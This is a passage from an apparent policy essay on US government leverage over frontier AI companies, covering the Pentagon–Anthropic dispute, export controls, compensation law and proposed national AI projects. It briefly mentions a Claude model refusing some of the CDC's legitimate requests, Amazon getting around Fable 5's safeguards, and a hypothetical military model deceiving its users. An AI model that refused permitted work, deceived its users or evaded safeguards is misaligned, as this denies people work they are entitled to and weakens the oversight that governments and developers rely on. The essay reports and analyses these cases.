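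Secrecy orders would help the government least. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, normally for a year at a time, and the inventor has a right to compensation. But AI companies protect their most valuable methods by not publishing or patenting them, and a file of model weights isn't an invention in the ordinary sense.

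### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until late 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

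In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

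Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since using the DPA would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger.

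The threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) was legally doubtful, though no court has ruled on it. If Hegseth had ordered the existing model without the contract terms, Anthropic could have argued that the regulations let it refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that those terms were negotiable because it already had its own version of them. If Hegseth had wanted a model retrained to do things Claude refused to do, Anthropic could have said that it didn't supply such a product.

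Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare concluded that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen to exclude the company instead.

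Negotiations continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memorandum that gave the government's reasons for calling the company an unacceptable threat.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. The first law, section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and acted without a reasonable basis. She added that the law did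 not let Hegseth ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April, that court refused to suspend the designation. It contrasted a limited financial risk to one company with judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

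The majority did not think Anthropic was malicious. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". He reasoned that because the company trained Claude not to do certain things, the Pentagon could fear that it would build a model that refused tasks the military considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

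The two rulings rest on different ways a supplier might influence a model. Lin had undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter, watch or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Katsas was more concerned with what the company might build into Claude before then. That is a real possibility, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why those tests would be inadequate.

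Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable case for the Pentagon's wider position, arguing that armed forces face operational uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and prevent contractors from using it in their defence work, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports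 in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

Exclusion can hurt a company that needs customers, but it gives the government no control over the company. In a local takeoff, it would also deprive the armed forces of the best AI. Losing access had already become awkward by April, when the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban.

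### Who took Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not sort users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

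The government has confirmed its role in the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July, in response to questions about the order, "It was based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, publicly confirmed that the controls had been lifted, according to Fortune (2026).

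Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is Commerce's own regulations, which allow it to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

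Both grounds are open to challenge. Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, but Commerce had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of software generally wasn't one. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it. The regulation about military intelligence targets particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners everywhere.

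In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House also asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee that the kind of letter Commerce had sent did not need the interagency review used for licences. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, but the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of federal agencies.

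The evidence of danger was also disputed. Anthropic said the software weaknesses Amazon had found by getting around Fable 5's safeguards were minor and that publicly available models could find them too. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had little choice but to comply before disputing the controls. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, in return for commitments on security and cooperation, but reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

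Export controls are therefore the fastest power the government has used against an AI model. They could also stop much of a company's research if its foreign employees lost access to its models. A president could use that threat to extract concessions, as Lutnick did, but could not use it to make the company hand over its models.

### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally award market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Model weights and training methods would probably count too.

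The government would have to pay even if it took over a company only temporarily. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused while running a coal mine seized during the Second World War. The government might also owe compensation if its allocation orders deprived a company of most of the use of its data centres.

The hardest argument in a local takeoff would be about what the company was worth on the day the government took it. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that compensation for a tugboat requisitioned in wartime should exclude the part of the tug's price that came from the government's own urgent need for tugs. By analogy, the government might refuse to pay for the military value of an AI model. The owners could answer that a system able to do most intellectual work would be worth trillions of dollars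 to civilian buyers alone.

Even at late 2026 prices, OpenAI or Anthropic would be very expensive to buy. Reuters reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars. That is about 20 times its reported annualised revenue of nearly 70 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at 380 billion dollars in February, but that price is badly out of date because its revenue has grown so much since then. At OpenAI's ratio, Anthropic's reported annualised revenue of 65 billion dollars would make it worth about 1.3 trillion.

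The table compares these figures with US national output, taken as $32 trillion a year. The data centre figure is Tom's Hardware's total for the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which include some spending abroad and on things other than AI.

| Item | Cost in dollars | Share of a year's US output |
|---|---|---|
| Buying OpenAI | 1.4 trillion | 4.4% |
| Buying Anthropic | 1.3 trillion | 4.1% |
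| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | 725 billion | 2.3% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year, at the same share today | 130 billion | 0.4% |
| Whole Manhattan Project, at the same share today | 320 billion | 1% |

Buying both companies would cost about 8.5 per cent of a year's output, more than eight times the share spent on the whole Manhattan Project. The purchase would not include most of the data centres they use, which belong to other companies. The valuations are uncertain, since one is a price OpenAI hoped to get and the other is extrapolated from it.

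The government could still afford the purchase in an emergency. It would cost a smaller share of economic output than Congress appropriated for COVID-19 in early 2020, and the government would get companies with large revenues in return. But a president might struggle to persuade Congress in time.

A government could also build a project around computing power without buying the companies. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that if the United States pooled the country's AI chips and spent a share of national output comparable to past national projects, it could train a model with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and would put the project about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

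Private spending has since grown far beyond the Manhattan Project's share of output. Another 130 billion dollars a year from the government would add less than a fifth to what the four companies in the table plan to spend. Most of the gain would now have to come from concentrating chips that are spread across many companies and purposes on a single model. A government could attempt this with allocation orders or contracts, but doing so would leave the companies' existing customers with much less computing power.

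### What a takeover could not compel

The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, so employees of a nationalised AI company could resign. Truman tried to get round this limit in May 1946 by asking Congress for power to draft striking railway workers into the Army. The House agreed by a large majority, but the Senate refused. In 1952, steelworkers walked out as soon as the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners, and they stayed out for more than seven weeks.

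The government could restrict what researchers did after they left. Secrecy agreements could stop them from revealing what they knew, and export rules can forbid Americans to help foreign competitors. The Commerce Department used such rules in 2022 to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Neither measure would make a reluctant researcher do good work. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

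Owning the weights would not necessarily make a model do what officials wanted, because its training determines which requests it refuses. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Officials who seized an AI company would need people who could make such changes without damaging the model, and some of those people might have quit over the seizure.

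## How much control can a government gain without owning the company?

A government that cannot easily buy an AI company can still put conditions on its contracts, ask to test new models, take some of its shares or call its directors. The American government tried all of these on technology companies in 2025 and 2026, with different results. Testing tells officials about a model and shares bring the Treasury money, but neither lets the government decide what a company trains or who may use the resulting model, the decisions that would matter most in a local takeoff.

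### The theory of soft nationalisation

The theory of soft nationalisation is a reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. It starts from much the same premises: private American companies lead in AI, AI will affect the balance of military power, and Washington is determined to keep its lead. But under this theory, officials would add controls a few at a time as new security worries came up, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. Ownership would remove the competition that helped produce the American lead, start an enormous legal fight and cost far more than officials need to spend to get what they want.

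Most controls can start small and become more intrusive. To watch a company, the government might ask for regular reports, then inspect it, then station officials there permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power reactors. To manage the company, it might begin with advisers and later choose directors and executives, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. To control research, it might require companies to report large training runs, then require approval for them, then ban some.

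So far the theory has been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's forecast. In 2026 the government added controls step by step and did not buy an AI company. But the theory doesn't predict how far the government will go, and ordinary regulation would satisfy it. American banks and drug makers also face inspections and need licences, and nobody calls them nationalised. The term is useful only if the state can steer a company's main decisions.

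### The trade-off between competence and control

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) seeks to explain, using decades of American policy on autonomous weapons, why a government that badly wants control would settle for so little of it. A state wants the companies that develop its military technology to be competent. It also wants to prevent "shirking", meaning poor effort, and "slippage", meaning that a company develops or uses technology in ways the state doesn't want, such as letting a rival have it. Strict control tends to damage the expertise that made the company useful, so the state cannot have as much of both competence and control as it would like.

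Johansen and Kruck distinguish four ways of dealing with this problem:

| | State builds its own capacity | State relies on rules |
|---|---|---|
| By command | Centralised capacity-building: the state does the work itself and no longer needs the companies | Hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring and penalties |
| By cooperation | Collaborative capacity-building: the state and companies pool their resources | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts |

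Johansen and Kruck argue that policymakers choose among four options according to how fast technology is changing and how strong the rivalry with other states is. Fast change makes officials depend on private experts, which favours soft regulation, while strong rivalry makes them want control, which favours doing the work inside the state. If both pressures are moderate, cooperation is enough. If both are strong, officials need the companies but no longer trust them to regulate themselves, so they turn to hard regulation. Every option leaves officials short of either expertise or control, so they keep reforming the system, and by Johansen and Kruck's account the United States has tried all four.

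Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts hard regulation in 2026, because technology was changing fast and the rivalry with China was strong. This prediction is about half right. The government set strict terms for the AI it bought for its armed forces, but it relied mostly on voluntary arrangements for the AI that companies developed for themselves, apart from the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic. Johansen and Kruck accept that the four modes can overlap, which is realistic but makes the theory hard to refute. Their evidence is also limited to one country and one kind of weapon.

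As companies produce more of the innovation, officials may want more control over them while becoming less able to impose it without harming the work. This applies especially well to a local takeoff, where it could happen within months.

### Contracts and classified networks

As a customer, a government can write conditions into a contract and stop paying if the supplier breaks them. This threat is powerful against a company that depends on defence work but weak against the leading AI companies. The annual value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was at most about 0.15 per cent of the company's reported annualised revenue in July 2026. The supply-chain-risk designation was a more serious threat because it could drive away other customers.

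Contracts give the government much more control over how its own forces use a model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later presidential memorandum. Once a model is on such a network, its maker may be unable to change it or see what soldiers ask it to do, as Anthropic was with Claude. A company in that position has to trust the Pentagon to keep any promise about how it will use the model.

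The later memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, was meant to remove any remaining power of this kind from suppliers. In it, Trump told agencies to make sure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to bring in advanced models quickly from several suppliers. The White House said the Biden memorandum that this one replaced had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

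The rule's obvious military purpose is to prevent a supplier from switching off a system during an operation. But it could also delay urgent repairs. If a company discovered that a model on a military network was deceiving its users, the company would need permission before changing the model.

The rule protects the copy that the armed forces already have, but a company could follow it and still refuse to supply the next model. That would soon matter, because at a doubling time of four months, the best model a year from now would handle tasks eight times as long as today's best. Having several suppliers solves this problem as long as their models are about equally capable. But in a local takeoff, seven of eight agreements might be with companies whose models were no longer worth using.

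Other parts of the memorandum would reduce the state's dependence on companies more directly. Trump ordered the construction of high-security computing centres for future AI systems and created a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. In Johansen and Kruck's terms, this is capacity-building, like the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. A government with its own chips and advisers could at least run a model handed over by a company, but it would need many more researchers to train a better one.

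### Early access to new models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for early access to the most capable models. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order, the government will develop a classified test of hacking ability, which companies may use to check whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the company can give the government secure early access for trusted partners to strengthen their defences. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses. It expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

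Early access is valuable for defence because a bank or power company with a few weeks' notice can repair a weakness before criminals get a tool that finds it. But the system would be a poor way to detect a local takeoff. The test measures hacking, so it might not cover a model exceptionally good at AI research but only fairly good at hacking. The system is also designed for models that a company intends to release, not those it keeps for its own research.

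Companies may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can hurt them in other ways. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that in the month of the order the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government therefore had real influence over two releases, although the order had just ruled out any formal power of approval.

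Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. They would prefer Congress to create an expert agency. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.

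Informal control is also weaker than it looks for practical reasons. A company cannot plan a year of research around what officials might say once the work is done, and a new president would not be bound by a predecessor's informal agreements. Informal pressure works best on a single imminent decision, such as a release.

### Government shares

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, using money it had awarded the company under earlier programmes. The deal made it Intel's biggest shareholder and gave it a claim on the company's future value. But it took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained almost no say in how Intel was run.

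Two months earlier, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government had received a single "golden share" rather than an investment stake. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters abroad, and a share with such terms can give a government more control than owning a tenth of a company.

The administration has also discussed taking shares in OpenAI. A 10 per cent stake would be worth 140 billion dollars at the 1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI hoped for. Shares on the same terms as the Intel deal would not let the government choose what OpenAI trained. Even ordinary voting shares might not help much, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors in the 2025 reorganisation. To get control, the government would have to negotiate something like the US Steel share, perhaps with a veto over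 very large training runs or over moving model weights abroad.

A large holding could make the government a less careful regulator. If officials delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the Treasury would lose 14 billion dollars on paper. A finance minister might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but would probably ask for strong evidence first. The half share Senator Sanders wants would make the loss five times as large, although it would also give the government real power if the shares carried votes.

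### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

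Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. The choice suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. Clayton has access to secret information that an ordinary regulator lacks, which could help him judge how far China has progressed or whether spies have infiltrated a company. But the accord gives him nothing to enforce. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reported that at the end of November there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement".

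The accord could still matter because it covers what happens inside the companies, which early access mostly does not. An auditor who can see unreleased models might notice a sudden acceleration in research. Anthropic has gone further by starting to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They might be the first people outside the company to notice a local takeoff. They could warn the government if their agreements allowed it, but officials would still need to find a power they could use to respond.

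### How Nvidia got its chief executive back

The government's most successful use of pressure in 2026 was over Jensen Huang's job as chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Huang has a close personal relationship with Trump. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November after he admitted to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman. The FBI was investigating reports that she had worked for the Chinese government, but the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and China denied that she was a spy. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, which draws on company filings and news reports, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him.

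*Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News) reports that administration officials spent the weekend planning how to get Huang back and offered Nvidia assurances. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that Vice President JD Vance helped put Trump's case to the directors (*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, WFTV). Semafor reported that Trump joined the board meeting by telephone. Trump would not confirm this, but he told CNBC that he "was represented at the board" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, another version of the AP story). He also said the directors had done "what we wanted them to do".

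Nvidia confirmed that senior officials had given the board their views, and said it was confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Members of Congress were less sure, and three House committees arranged to interview him. There were also inquiries into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls.

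Three days after the announcement, the *Washington Post*, citing three people, reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. An unnamed official said the government could use the law to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, which would cut its profits. According to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), a Pentagon official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened". The *Post*'s report was about discussions among officials, so even if it is right, it does not show that anybody threatened the board.

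The directors also had a good commercial reason to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors wanted Huang back. White House pressure probably explains the speed of the reversal better than it explains the decision. The board had refused on Tuesday, but after watching the share price it might eventually have given in without a call from anyone.

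Even so, the president had a large say in who would run one of the world's most important companies, although the government didn't own it and he gave it no formal order. Earlier, in August 2025, he had tried to force a chief executive out, demanding that Intel's Lip-Bu Tan resign because of his links with Chinese companies. Tan kept his job, and two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake in the company.

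Cases like these are poor evidence that governments could use informal pressure to govern AI. In the Nvidia case, while the FBI inquiry was still open, the administration vouched for a man the president was friendly with. A president could use the same influence to make a company more careful or to make it drop a safety rule that annoyed him, and outsiders might not know which he had done.

### Control over use, but not over training

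The table compares what each measure gives a government that does not own the company, assuming that the company obeys the law and that the shares come on the same terms as in the Intel deal.

| Measure | Control over what the company trains | Control over how people use the model | What else the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contracts | Only over models the company agrees to build to order | Strong for the armed forces' own copies | Access to the model |
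| Rule against disabling systems | None | Strong for copies already installed | A reliable supply |
| Voluntary early access | None | Little, though officials can ask for a delay | Warning of new dangers |
| Minority shareholding | None | None | Money if the company does well |
| White House Accord | None that the state can enforce | None that the state can enforce | Possibly, better information |
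| Export controls | Indirect, by cutting off foreign staff | Strong, but mainly as a way to stop use | Concessions from the company |
| Informal pressure | Unpredictable | Sometimes strong for a single release | Favours and influence over appointments |

A government has the most control where it is the user or where it only wants to stop something. None of the measures lets it order a company to train a particular model, and only export controls give it a strong, if clumsy, legal way to interrupt research.

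Combining several measures would give the government more control than the table suggests. Suppose officials learned through early access that a company's new model was dangerous. They could threaten export controls to delay its release, then offer a large contract if the company put the model on a secure government network. This would probably work on a company that needed customers and foreign staff, but it would work less well on one whose AI had already taken over most of its research, because that company could keep advancing for months without releasing anything.

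### Two companies ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law based on five principles. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell.
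- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside the companies.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a company could use it to develop its successor.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability if the safeguards were not good enough.

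The last principle would let officials stop a company from training a model that no customer would ever see, a power the government lacked in 2026. According to Ya Libnan, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. But he opposed stopping AI development altogether, because he thought authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The waiting period is the proposal most directly aimed at recursive self-improvement. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, a company can go through at most about four generations a year, however fast its AI works. A 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days, which would allow 26. These are upper limits, since training also takes time. The rule would not limit how much better each generation could be than the last, and companies that update their models continually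 could easily dispute what counts as a new one.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next big model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay put Anthropic at some disadvantage, which makes his support for a law more credible, but it was short compared with the 343 days Roosevelt's government took to put Groves in charge.

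Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Ya Libnan, companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shared human aims, if it was far beyond their understanding. They also defended competition between companies as protection against concentrated power, which is hard to reconcile with a single government project. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* found Amodei's proposal more detailed and explicit about limits than the other companies' proposals.

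David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, but the many businesses making small custom models cannot. A law that applied only to highly capable models would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

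Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar said Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Sanders have a bill to do so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to the premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, which he thinks Amodei asserts without arguing for it. If thezvi is right, a regulator could enforce all five principles and still approve a disastrous model, because nobody would know which safeguards were good enough.

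A power to block training would also be only a veto. Officials could hold back a company's next model, but they could not make its researchers work on something else. In a local takeoff, a veto might be enough at first, because it would stop the leader from getting further ahead while the government decided what to do. The government would then have less reason to seize the company in a panic. But rivals would catch up in the meantime, including any in China that the law did not reach. According to the theory of soft nationalisation, Washington would not accept this unless China agreed to slow down too.

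Congress had passed no such law by the end of November. According to the Business Times, the chances of one passing had improved after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI, but the president had shown no enthusiasm for compulsory limits.

Companies rarely ask the state for the kind of control that Johansen and Kruck expect to damage them. The leading AI companies are probably asking because they are close together, so each would accept a limit on itself in return for the same limit on its rivals. A company that had pulled far ahead would gain much less from that bargain and might stop asking for it. If Congress wants the leading company to accept a veto over training without resisting, it will probably have to pass the law before a local takeoff begins.

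## How could a government AI project be organised?

A government that wanted more than a veto would have to run AI research itself or pay someone else to. Officials would need to decide who owned the models and data centres, who gave the orders, who did the research, how much the public knew and who could stop the work. The best-known proposals are fairly clear about funding and research, but most are vague about who could stop a project.

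### Bombs, moon landings and vaccines

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is much less like the Manhattan Project than it sounds. The Commission mainly wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the goods they needed. DX is the higher of two priority levels under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers would fill these companies' orders first. The companies would keep their property and staff. The recommendation contains no rules on secrecy and no procedure for stopping if the AI turned out to be dangerous.

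Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI risks, was more concerned with spies and saboteurs. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its founders Jeremie and Edouard Harris described an attack costing about 20,000 dollars that could put a two-billion-dollar data centre out of action for six months or more. If they are right, a government could not create a secure project just by taking over existing data centres. Any such project would need new sites with security built in from the start, and a local takeoff might not leave time to build them.

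Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo moon programme as a model (*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). They estimate that Apollo took about the same share of national output each year as the Manhattan Project, but it was public and led by civilians. They think a secret military project would destroy public trust in AI, much as the association with bombs damaged nuclear power, even though by their count nuclear power killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They think it could also provoke a race with China to build power stations and data centres, which China is very good at building.

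Chessen and Martell's programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, collect data on how experts solve problems, build power stations and pay for safety research. It would also fund approaches to AI that companies neglect, in case China succeeded with one of them. Little of this involves training the most capable model, because they expect AGI to be useful in many fields rather than to be a "wonder weapon". Their design therefore suits a diffuse takeoff. If one company's model were far ahead, the government would still need to decide what to do about that company.

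Chessen and Martell do not explain who could halt the work, but Apollo gives a partial answer. After a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months, although it was racing the Soviet Union. Congress held public hearings on the fire, which it could hardly have done after an accident at Los Alamos.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, is a closer precedent in one respect, because private companies already knew how to make the product. The health and defence departments ran it together. They backed several vaccines at once and paid for mass production before the trials had finished, but the companies owned the vaccines. Pfizer turned down development money and signed a contract only to sell doses. A similar AI project might pay several companies to produce something specific,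 such as a system that finds and repairs weaknesses in power station software.

Warp Speed also had an outside check in the Food and Drug Administration, which did not answer to the programme's heads and could refuse to authorise a vaccine until trials on tens of thousands of volunteers had produced good results. No American agency has that power over AI models, and nobody knows how to run an equivalent trial. Even if somebody did, the trial might come too late, because a dangerous AI model, unlike an untested vaccine in a freezer, could do damage during training or while its developers were using it for research.

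### A company that the whole world could buy into

Nick Bostrom wants governments to promise not to take over AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes one or more companies that sell shares to investors worldwide, including the governments of rival countries, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. The host government would keep its power to regulate, so it could vet staff, block unsafe products and stop the development of more advanced models until they met its standards. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this model, so its supporters should mostly resist changes such as nationalisation.

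He argues that powerful people who owned shares would want to protect property rights, and that foreign rivals would have less reason to race or to attack the company. He also thinks his model would be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population.

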